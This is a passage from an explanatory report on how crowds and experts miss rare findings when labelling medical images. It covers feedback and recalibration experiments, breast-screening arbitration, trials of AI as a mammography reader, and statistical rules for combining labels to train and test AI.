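Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs to test whether a developer could prevent these misses by changing the feedback or the form of the answer. The app gave feedback on a third of the images, whose labels were already known. The other two-thirds were the images to be labelled, and in every condition 20% of them showed blast cells.

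The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for two groups, the same share as in the images to be labelled, and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered "yes" or "no" and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Prizes depended on performance on the feedback images, and users giving probabilities could expect to score highest by reporting what they believed. The crowd's answer was the average of nine people's answers, and an average above 50% counted as a blast.

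| Blasts in feedback | Form of answer | One person: misses | One person: false alarms | Crowd of nine: misses | Crowd of nine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | under 3% |
| 20% | Probability | 35–40% | 10–15% | well under 28% | under 3% |
| 50% | Yes or no | lower than with 20% | higher than with 20% | lower than with 20% | higher than with 20% |
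| 50% | Probability | lower than with 20% | higher than with 20% | lower than with 20% | higher than with 20% |

Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, so the two kinds of error became much more equal. All four groups labelled the same images, so the change came from the feedback people received.

Wolfe (2022) offers an explanation in *How one block of trials influences the next*. Suppose someone misses 20% of blasts and wrongly flags 20% of healthy cells. If 20 of 100 feedback images are blasts, the app will report four misses and 16 false alarms, and the natural response is to label fewer cells as blasts. If 50 are blasts, it will report ten of each, so the person has no such reason to label fewer cells as blasts.

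The prizes probably added to the effect. People who answered "yes" or "no" won prizes for accuracy on the feedback images, and someone who always said "no" would score 80% when a fifth of those images were blasts but only 50% when half were. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of what people learned about prevalence. A developer who wants fewer misses could use balanced feedback and reward balanced accuracy.

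Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made no clear difference to individuals, but it helped crowds when 20% of the cells in their feedback were blasts. Suppose five people put the chance that a cell is a blast at 40%, and four put it at 80%. A majority vote would classify the cell as healthy, because yes-or-no answers leave out the first five people's doubts. Averaging all nine probabilities gives 58%, which would classify it as a blast.

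### How long feedback affects judgments of skin images

Wolfe's own experiment tested the effect of feedback on how people judged skin images. On DiagnosUs, 803 people judged whether lesions were melanomas or moles, with or without feedback. In each block of 80 images, either 20% or 50% were melanomas. The group included 337 medical students and 145 people with no medical experience, but only one doctor who identified as a dermatologist.

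With feedback, people were more willing to say "mole" in the 20% blocks and missed more melanomas. Without feedback, prevalence made no reliable difference. Medical students told the lesions apart better than the others did, but there was no sign that expertise reduced the prevalence effect.

The effects of feedback carried over into the next block, whatever that block's prevalence. People became less willing to say "melanoma" after a 20% block with feedback and more willing after a 50% block with feedback. Wolfe found no sign that the effect faded between the first and second half of the next block, or with longer gaps between blocks, some of which lasted more than a day. A crowd's labels may therefore depend on which task its members did beforehand. A developer could have people practise with feedback on a balanced set before they label images in which melanoma is rare.

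Laboratory evidence from other search tasks supports that approach. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports some evidence that such bursts also help at airports, but its authors had not had a chance to try them in radiology.

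### Recalibrating the answers

A developer can also correct people's probabilities afterwards, using the images whose answers are known. If blasts make up 75% of the cells to which a crowd gives an average probability of 36%, then future answers of 36% should become 75%. Epping and colleagues make this correction with the formula

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*

where *p* is the original probability, *f* is the corrected one, and ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is the natural logarithm of the odds. An *α* above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, and a positive *β* raises them all. A computer chooses the values of *α* and *β* that best fit the known answers.

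With *α* = 3 and *β* = 2.8, for example, the correction raises a probability of 36% to about 75%. The original log odds are −0.575, and multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives 1.07. The same values lower 10% to about 2%, so cells that the crowd thought very unlikely to be blasts get an even lower probability.

The researchers first recalibrated each person's judgments separately. Among people whose feedback contained 20% blasts, this raised individual misses from between 35% and 40% to about 60%, and cut false alarms to about 3%. The rarity of blasts helps to explain these changes. If someone finds 62.5% of blasts and wrongly flags 12.5% of healthy cells, only 56% of the cells they flag are blasts when the prevalence is 20%. Recalibration therefore moves many of their less certain "yes" answers below 50%. Epping and colleagues add that each person saw a modest number of known images, which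 can make individual corrections unstable.

Crowds still missed about 55% of the blasts when these corrected answers were averaged. An average of well-calibrated opinions stays too close to the starting probability when people hold different evidence. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts, so the starting probability is 20%, and two people with independent evidence each put the chance that a particular cell is a blast at 40%. Combining their evidence gives 64%, but the average of their estimates is still 40%.

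Also recalibrating the crowd's average corrected this, reducing misses to about 9% of blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Among 1,000 cells of which 200 are blasts, a crowd answering "yes" or "no" would miss 56, while the fully recalibrated crowd would miss 18 and raise about 24 false alarms. Misses now fell as the number of judgments per cell grew.

As long as *α* is positive, recalibrating the average does not change how the cells rank from most to least suspicious, so it changes yes-or-no decisions only by moving the cut-off. With the values in the illustration, any cell with an original average above 28% counts as a blast. The method is a quorum rule applied to probabilities, with a threshold set from the known answers.

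Requiring fewer votes to call a cell a blast might therefore have helped the yes-or-no votes about as much as recalibration helped the probabilities. If nine people each found 62.5% of blasts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of healthy cells, and their errors were independent, requiring four votes instead of five would cut misses from 22% to 7% and raise false alarms from 0.2% to 1.8%. Real crowds would do worse because their members share errors. The researchers recalibrated only the probabilities, so the fall from 28% to 9% doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes.

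### What the image classifiers learned

Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of crowd labels and tested them against the specialists' labels on cells not used in training. The classifiers largely repeated the crowds' errors. They missed more blasts when trained on labels from people whose feedback contained 20% blasts than on labels from people whose feedback contained 50%. Among classifiers trained on labels from people with 20% feedback, the one trained on fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest.

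The classifier did not fully copy the crowd's errors. With yes-or-no labels and 20% feedback, the crowd missed 28% of blasts and the classifier missed 24%. This is probably because a classifier learns from many similar cells at once, so a few wrong labels among mostly correct ones have less influence. That doesn't help when a crowd mislabels nearly every cell of a certain kind.

The classifiers' probabilities were also less well calibrated than the labels they had learned from in every condition, so a developer who recalibrates the labels would still need to check the finished system's probabilities. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, a related paper using DiagnosUs data, found that classifiers trained on recalibrated probabilities were more accurate and closer to experts' judgments. But it also found a trade-off between giving correct probabilities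 and being uncertain about the same images as people are.

### From one case in five to one in a hundred

Blasts made up 20% of the images in the field experiment, but fewer than 1% of women in breast screening have cancer. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. The more prevalence dropped, the more people shifted towards answering "no", so the miss rate in a screening task could be higher than any in the field experiment. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game in which players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

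Even if the error rates stayed the same, a cell that the crowd flags would be less likely to be a blast at low prevalence. If the crowd misses 9% of blasts and wrongly flags 3% of other cells, 88% of the cells it flags are blasts at a prevalence of 20%, but fewer than a quarter are at 1%. A calibrated probability of 75% at a prevalence of 20% would similarly fall to about 11% at 1%. A developer would have to adjust the probabilities for prevalence before using them to decide which cases need a check.

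Recalibration and balanced feedback both need known answers. The feedback set in the field experiment used 116 different blast cells, and it may be hard to collect that many confirmed cases of a rare disease. Those answers must also be right. Three specialists labelled the 748 cells that Lyu and colleagues used, which came from the same medical centre, and all three agreed on only 547. If the specialists all tend to make the same mistake, recalibration will carry it into the crowd's judgments.

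The field experiment also tested only one task, with two possible answers and a single cell in each picture. The 600 healthy images to be labelled were 150 photographs, each shown in four orientations, so they were less varied than a real set would be. A mammogram has to be searched, so people can also miss a cancer by stopping too soon. Correcting the crowd's probabilities cannot recover a tumour that nobody looked at.

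Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs, has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive co-authored the field experiment, and Epping lists the company as an affiliation. The company also collected the data for Wolfe's skin experiment free of charge. Lyu and colleagues confirmed the influence of feedback without using the platform, although Trueblood worked on both blood-cell projects. Their experiment did not test recalibration. An independent trial of recalibration at a prevalence near 1% would provide much stronger evidence.

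## Breast screening: how disagreements between readers are settled

Breast screening is the largest working system in which experts settle disagreements about a rare, serious disease. European programmes usually have two people read every mammogram. When they disagree, someone has to decide whether to call the woman back for tests. Biopsies and cancer registries later show which reader was right in many of these cases, so researchers can use real patients' screening records to test rules for cases in which only one reader would call the woman back.

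### From two readings to one decision

In BreastScreen Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, two radiologists separately score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the woman gets a negative result. If either gives a 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. A recalled woman has more imaging and, if the finding still looks suspicious, a biopsy.

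Programmes differ mainly in what they do after a disagreement. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) describe 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Thirteen sent disputed mammograms to a third reader, and 33 sent them to a group of two or more. In the Dutch data in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a flag from either radiologist was enough for a recall. Wolf and colleagues note that a single radiologist usually decides in the United States.

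A third reader who breaks a tie gives the same verdict as a majority vote of three, with fewer readings. Unlike an independent voter, the third reader also knows that a colleague suspected cancer. Disputed mammograms contain cancer more often than ordinary ones, so this knowledge may weaken the tendency to miss rare targets.

Double reading provides two independent opinions only if the second reader doesn't know what the first one decided. In the English data, second readers could see the first decision for about two-thirds of the women. When the first reader wanted a recall, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. Cooper and colleagues conclude that some second readers were following the first. Most centres discuss a case only when the readers disagree, so if the second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, there is no discussion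 that could correct it. Centres that hid the first decision recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers, but their first readers also recalled fewer women, so hiding the decision can't explain the whole difference in recalls.

### How often readers disagree

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screen. The two radiologists reading each screen disagreed about 7.4% of the women. In England, readers disagreed about 3.6% of 401,682 women, according to data in Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. The Norwegian rate is probably higher because a score of "probably benign" counts as a flag there, while English readers choose whether to recall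 the woman. English readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at their first screen but 2.8% at later ones, when the readers had earlier mammograms for comparison.

Readers disagree about a substantial minority of cancers. In Norway, one of the two radiologists had cleared 697 (23%) of the 3,024 women whose cancer the programme found. In England, at least one reader wanted to recall 3,931 women who had a cancer diagnosis by their next screen, and the readers had disagreed about 680 (17%) of them. Requiring both readers to vote for recall would therefore miss roughly a fifth of the cancers that at least one reader flagged.

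Most disputed cases are false alarms, though, and panels clear most of them. Norwegian radiologists recalled 25% of the women they had disagreed about, and 8% of those recalled had cancer. Smaller audits give similar figures. At a unit in Coventry, third readers recalled 27% of 5,635 disputed cases, and 8% of those women had cancer (Garnett (2011), *Arbitration cancers*). At a unit in Northern Ireland, consensus meetings recalled 38% of 815 disputed cases and found 40 cancers (Robinson and Johnston (2024), *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*).

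It also matters who disagrees. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in varying pairs, and second readings followed by discussion found 37 extra cancers. The two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of these, so a lone "yes" from either of them deserved more attention than one from the other six.

Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, can make readers look more consistent on the cases they dispute more often. At later screens, readers in England disagreed about 9.8% of women with cancer and 2.6% of women without it, yet kappa was 0.80 for women with cancer and only about 0.5 for the rest. Two readers who each clear about 97% of healthy women would agree on 94% of them by chance, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Among women with cancer, chance agreement is only about 50%. Quinn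 and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening, and the same problem would affect anyone using it to check people who label a rare disease for an AI.

### Comparing the rules on 10,000 women

The Norwegian results can be used to compare several rules on the same mammograms. Out of every 10,000 women, both radiologists clear 8,973, both flag 292, and they disagree about 735. After discussion, they recall 225 of the women they both flagged and 181 of those they disagreed about.

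| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist decides alone | 659 | 55 to 60 |
| Recall only if both flag | 292 | 48 to 49 |
| Recall if either flags | 1,027 | 62 to 70 |
| Discuss every flagged case | 406 | 62 |

Only the last row describes what the programme did. The higher figures in the other rows include every cancer diagnosed within about two years in women who were flagged but not recalled. Some of those tumours were probably not visible at the first screen, so the true numbers lie within the ranges. The first row assumes that each radiologist made half of the disputed flags.

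Discussion finds about 14 more cancers than recalling only women with two flags, and raises about 100 more false alarms, or seven for each extra cancer. Recalling every flagged woman would find at most about eight more cancers than discussion and raise over 600 more false alarms, or at least 76 for each extra cancer. Discussion is therefore the best of these rules if missing a cancer is worse than about seven false alarms but not as bad as 76. If missing a cancer is at least as bad as 76 false alarms, the best rule depends on how many of the eight cancers were already visible.

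English data also support settling disagreements between two readers over relying on one. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women. For every 10,000, the first reader alone would have recalled 476 and found 80 cancers. The two readers together flagged 619, but after arbitration only 408 were recalled, and 88 cancers were found.

The Dutch rule of recalling a woman if either radiologist flags her performed much better than expected from the Norwegian table. Among 99,013 screens, the second radiologist's flags led to 612 extra recalls, which detected 82 extra cancers, or only about six or seven false alarms per cancer. The first Dutch radiologist recalled 3.0% of women, while the average Norwegian radiologist flagged 6.6%. Readers probably flag fewer doubtful cases when every flag leads straight to a recall. A developer who changes the rule for combining votes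 should therefore expect people to vote differently.

### Cancers that the panel cleared

Arbitration reduces recalls "with minimal reduction in cancer detection rates", according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The Norwegian follow-up helps show how small that reduction is. Of the 27,008 women whom radiologists disagreed about and then cleared after discussion, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer within about two years, 97 between screens and 243 at the next screen.

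If all 340 cancers found later were already visible at the first screen, the discussions wrongly cleared about a third of the cancers among disputed cases. The share is 12% if only the 97 found between screens are counted. Neither figure is exact, because a tumour can appear after the first screen or in a different place from the one the first reader was concerned about. The next-screen count is also incomplete, since about a fifth of the women had no later screen in the data.

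The overruled radiologist's doubt still helped predict cancer. Women cleared after a disagreement were more than twice as likely to be diagnosed with cancer later as women whom both radiologists had cleared at once (1.3% against about 0.5%). Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting the women cleared after a disagreement back after one year instead of two, a middle course between recalling them immediately and treating their cases as settled. Among 10,000 women screened, this would mean about 554 extra screens to find up to seven cancers sooner.

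But discussion can't help when neither reader sees anything suspicious. Of the 911 cancers diagnosed between screens in the Norwegian data, 735 (81%) were in women whom both radiologists had cleared, so better arbitration would not have found them.

### Cases flagged only by an AI

An AI can act as an additional reader, and several prospective studies have measured how panels respond when it disagrees with the radiologists. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI read each woman's mammograms independently. If any of them flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's score and markings. The three readers together found 269 cancers among 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Flags from the two radiologists alone would have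 led to 250 being found, and flags from one radiologist and the AI would have led to 261.

A later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, shows what happened to the flagged cases from 54,991 of the women.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% |
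| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 484 | 82.6% | 137 | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, but they found half as many cancers among the women the radiologist flagged. They recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists flagged and the AI cleared, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. Flags from a radiologist and the AI together were much stronger evidence of cancer than flags from two radiologists but not the AI, probably because two radiologists are more likely to make the same mistake.

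The high cancer rate among recalled AI-only cases could mean that the panels chose the right ones, or that they recalled too few. They cleared 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. If 1.3% of those women later developed cancer, the Norwegian rate for disputed cases, that would be about 23 cancers, more than the 19 the panels found. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the investigators planned to count such cancers once enough time had passed.

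A German panel recalled a much larger share of the women flagged only by AI than the Swedish panels did. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. The AI flagged 861 cases that neither reader had flagged. The panel recalled 149 (17%) of them and found ten cancers (6.7% of those recalled). Per 100 AI-only flags, the German panel recalled about 17 women and found 1.2 cancers, compared with about five recalls and 1.0 cancers for the Swedish panels. The extra recalls in Germany seem to have led to few additional cancer detections, although the two studies used different AI systems and populations.

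Finding those ten cancers in the German programme meant 61% more cases for the panel to discuss and 22% more recalls. Nine of the ten were invasive but of a relatively slow-growing type, so some might never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Lehnen and colleagues therefore advise against removing a human reader, though they acknowledge that these numbers are small.

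Panels can't recall everyone an AI flags. In an evaluation of 9,547 cases, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, the AI would have recalled 13.6% of women, compared with 3.2% for human double reading with discussion. Lehnen and colleagues describe a programme in Hungary where a single radiologist, instead of a panel, checked the cases that only the AI had flagged. The programme found 7% more cancers than double reading alone. One reviewer costs less than a panel, but can dismiss the AI's flag without anyone else looking at the case.

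### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI assessed each mammogram and also determined how many radiologists would read it.

In the trial as described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to reveal only after looking at the images themselves. The researchers let them see the score from the start, hoping this would make them more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false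 alarms when it wasn't.

Radiologists made every final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. The AI labelled 655 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues argue that this shows why radiologists need the final say, since recalling all 655 would have meant many more false alarms. Whether the radiologists were right to clear the other 400 women depends on how many of them later developed cancer.

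*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which the table combines with those from the earlier report.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers between screens, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
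| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms, while doing 44% fewer readings. Cancers diagnosed between screens were 12% less common, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support did not raise the number of these cancers by more than 20%.

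The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening, since the AI group had only about 11 fewer cancers diagnosed between screens. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although two random groups of similar size should have about the same number. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would come from cancers still undiscovered in the standard group, or from cancers found with AI support that would never have caused trouble. Harmless cancers are a less likely explanation for most of the additional cases, because most were small and invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive kind.

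The extra cancers also included aggressive ones. Radiologists with AI support found 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the standard group. The AI used essentially the same algorithm that missed four such cancers in Germany, but in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram and could find cancers the AI missed.

The trial can't show which part of the procedure helped most, because the scores, the markings and the choice of one or two readers all changed together. It also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls relatively few women. A programme with more false alarms might get different results.

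### What carries over to feedback for AI

A developer collecting labels or ratings could escalate cases the same way. Two people would judge each case separately, and a panel would consider any case that either flagged. At the Norwegian rates, this would send about one case in ten to the panel. In MASAI, radiologists working alone could also refer a case because they were unsure, and 3.8% of examinations went to a meeting, almost the same share as under double reading. Raters of AI outputs could have the same option, so that a doubtful case reaches a second person even when only one was assigned.

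Developers should keep both readers' original votes after the panel has decided, because an overruled flag can still signal a higher risk. A training set could store the two votes, the panel's verdict and the reason for it. Developers could then give disputed cases less weight in training, or check them again when new evidence arrives.

Follow-up is harder for an AI developer to copy. Screening programmes can link their decisions to cancer registries and count the cancers they missed, including those that no reader flagged. A developer can do something similar for images if the patients' later diagnoses are available. Without them, a record of disagreements shows how often the panel sided with each rater, but not how often the panel was right. The developer would also need to check cases on which everyone agreed, because most of the Norwegian cancers that appeared between screens came from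 that group.

Screening also relies on people with extensive practice at one task. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. They don't all have to be radiologists, and DOTmed reports a study in which radiographers trained to read mammograms did as well as radiologists in key areas. This supports using raters from outside a specialty if they have thorough training in the specific task.

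Screening readers answer an unusually narrow question, whether a woman needs more tests, and those tests then check their suspicion. A doctor rating an AI's written advice may have to judge whether it is accurate, whether it leaves out a warning, and whether a frightened patient would understand it. No later test can settle a disagreement about how much each of these matters.

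## Combining labels from experts and nonexperts to train and test AI

Screening programmes can check many disputed readings against a later biopsy. Developers often can't do this for the images they label, but they still need labels to train and test an AI. Suppose a dermatologist labels a photograph "melanoma" and three medical students label it "mole". Whether the dermatologist's label is kept depends on how the developer handles the disagreement. The developer could count the votes, have the four people discuss the image, use their other answers to estimate who is more likely to be right, or keep all four labels.

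### Voting and discussion

A majority vote labels the photograph a mole. An AI trained on that label learns to treat the photograph the same as one that all four people called a mole. If the photograph is in a test set instead, an AI that correctly recognises the melanoma is marked wrong.

Discussion gives the dissenter a chance to show the others what they missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much this changed the labels for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded a test set of 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final grades counted as moderate or worse disease.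 A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

Discussion more often raised a grade than lowered it. Some disagreements arose because dust on the camera lens looked like the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early disease. Others arose because the specialists drew the line between two grades in different places, and many of these disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. However, the specialists were compared with a consensus they had reached themselves, so the figures don't prove that the extra 11.9% had the disease. A persuasive colleague could also talk the others into a wrong grade.

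The adjudicated grades also made the AI's improvement easier to see. When Krause and colleagues trained their system on sharper images, its area under the curve for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but only slightly against the majority grades. A developer with only the majority grades might have abandoned a useful change. The system is out of date, but noisy test labels can hide progress in newer systems just as easily.

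### Estimating the diagnoses and the raters' errors together

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight raters without an answer key. If the true diagnoses were known, anyone could count each rater's errors, and if the error rates were known, anyone could work out the likely diagnoses. The Dawid–Skene model starts with a rough guess at the diagnoses and alternates between these two calculations until the results settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out both steps. For each image,

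chance of diagnosis *k* ∝ (share of all images with diagnosis *k*) × (product of each rater's chance of giving the label they gave, if *k* is true)

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Then, for each rater,

chance of answering *j* when *k* is true = (sum of the chances of *k* over images the rater labelled *j*)/(sum of the chances of *k* over all images)

The model gives each rater a separate error rate for each diagnosis, so it can distinguish someone who misses melanomas from someone who often mistakes other lesions for melanomas.

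The next table shows an invented set of 20 images. The expert is right about all of them, while the three nonexperts all miss the same four melanomas. The developer sees the labels but not the true diagnoses.

| Images | Expert | Three nonexperts | True diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Melanoma | All say melanoma | Melanoma |
| 4 | Melanoma | All say mole | Melanoma |
| 3 | Mole | One says melanoma, a different person each time | Mole |
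| 9 | Mole | All say mole | Mole |

We use the majority vote as the initial guess, which gives four melanomas and 16 moles. The expert flagged all four supposed melanomas and four of the supposed moles. Each nonexpert flagged all four supposed melanomas and only one supposed mole. To avoid error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer per diagnosis for each rater. The expert's estimated sensitivity is then (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83.3%, and the estimated false-alarm rate is (4 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 27.8%.

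| | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated false-alarm rate | "Melanoma" multiplies the odds by | "Mole" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 83.3% | 27.8% | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| Each nonexpert | 83.3% | 11.1% | 7.5 | 0.19 |

The model's estimate of the expert's accuracy is now lower than its estimates for the nonexperts, because the initial guess counted four of the expert's correct diagnoses as false alarms. For the four melanomas that only the expert flagged, the odds start at 4 to 16, and the four labels change them to 0.25 × 3.0 × 0.1875³ = 0.005, or an estimated 0.5% chance of melanoma. The same calculation gives 1.5% for a harmless mole that one nonexpert wrongly flagged. A second round leaves the chance for the four melanomas at about 0.6%, so repetition doesn't correct the mistake.

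This happens because the model assumes that raters' errors are independent. It treats the three nonexperts' labels as three independent pieces of evidence against the expert's label, and its estimate of the nonexperts' accuracy rises each time they agree with each other.

A few biopsies can change these estimates. Suppose biopsies prove that two of the four disputed images show melanoma, and the developer sets those two labels to melanoma. The expert's estimated false-alarm rate falls to 18.8%, and the nonexperts' estimated sensitivity falls to 62.5%. For the two disputed images without a biopsy, the estimated chance of melanoma rises from 0.5% to 14%. If the developer recorded only the more likely diagnosis, both would still be labeled "mole." But if missing a melanoma is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold for further tests is a 4.8% chance of melanoma, and both images now exceed it.

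The choice of cases to biopsy matters a great deal. In this example, biopsying two melanomas that everyone had flagged would have changed nothing, because the model had already classified them correctly. Biopsy results can also be wrong. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' study of suspicious skin lesions, the expert panel disagreed with the local pathologist's diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. A developer could anchor the model only on cases where several pathologists agree, but those cases may not include the early melanomas that raters find hardest.

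*VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, combines known answers with extra initial trust in experts. Its developers credited their in-house experts with the equivalent of 50 correct answers before the calculation began. Giving the expert in the example the same credit for each diagnosis raises the chance for the disputed images to only 2% without biopsies and to 42% with the two biopsies. Extra trust therefore does little without known answers, but adds a good deal to them.

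A related model called GLAD also estimates how easy each image is. It sets a rater's chance of being right at 1/(1 + e^(−*ability* × *easiness*)), so the rater's log-odds weight equals ability times easiness. A difficult image therefore shrinks everyone's weight in the same proportion. If the three nonexperts together outweigh the expert on an easy image, they also outweigh the expert on a hard one, although the result is less certain, which may prompt someone to check the image.

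Other developers set the weights by rank. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) weights each rater's marks on an eye photograph by the rater's confidence multiplied by a number for expertise. This number is 0.9 to 1 for an expert ophthalmologist, 0.1 to 0.3 for a medical student, and below 0.1 for someone with no medical background. If the weights of equally confident raters were added up, an expert at 0.95 would outweigh three students at 0.2 each, but not five. Rank can be a poor guide to accuracy, as the study of British family doctors found. The protocol also discards images on which agreement is too low, which probably removes some of the cases most useful for training an AI.

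### Tests of the combining rules on real labels

The Dawid–Skene model has no clear advantage over majority vote when all the raters are experts. In *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists, each with over ten years' experience, marked cells on 446 microscope images and sorted them into 34 categories. A senior pathologist then reviewed all 14,579 marks and settled on 6,402 cells. Among cells that the combined marks located correctly, majority vote matched the senior pathologist's category 90.3% of the time and Dawid–Skene 89.3%. Si and colleagues suggest that reliable experts leave little for a more complex model to correct. The number of categories may also have hurt Dawid–Skene, because it has to estimate more than 1,100 error rates for each pathologist.

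The comparison provides little evidence about lone dissenters. Of the cells, 34.8% had a mark from only one of the four pathologists, and just 11.4% had marks from all four. When only one person has marked a cell, there are no competing categories to vote on, and the accuracy figures don't measure whether the cell should have been marked at all. The reference standard was also one person's judgment, made after seeing everyone else's.

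Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, tested what happens to a finding that only one of two readers reports. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The researchers then used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, to measure how well automatic rules reproduced the settled labels.

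| Rule for combining two readers | Partial lung collapse | Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only if both flag it | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Positive if either flags it | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

Because the senior radiologist ruled only on disagreements, these results suggest that the rulings usually favored the reader who had reported a finding. Breast screening panels, by contrast, cleared most disputed cases. A developer should therefore have a specialist settle a sample of disagreements, and check how often the specialist confirms the reported finding, before choosing a rule for the rest.

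With only two raters, the Dawid–Skene model has no majority to help it estimate which one makes more mistakes. But MACE, a related model that gives less weight to raters it estimates to be unreliable, also scored about 0.90. Two models that look similar can therefore treat a case in opposite ways when only one rater says "yes".

### How the reference standard changes an AI's score

Many chest X-ray datasets take their labels from reports radiologists wrote during patient care. Fytas and colleagues had the same two radiologists label those reports separately, without looking at the X-rays. Of the 794 findings in the settled image labels, 59% were negative in the report labels. Of the 618 findings in the report labels, 40% were negative in the image labels.

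The choice between the two sets of labels changed which AI model looked best. For partial lung collapse, the model that ranked first against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels. Rankings were much more stable for fluid around the lungs, which radiologists can recognise more easily without knowing the patient's history.

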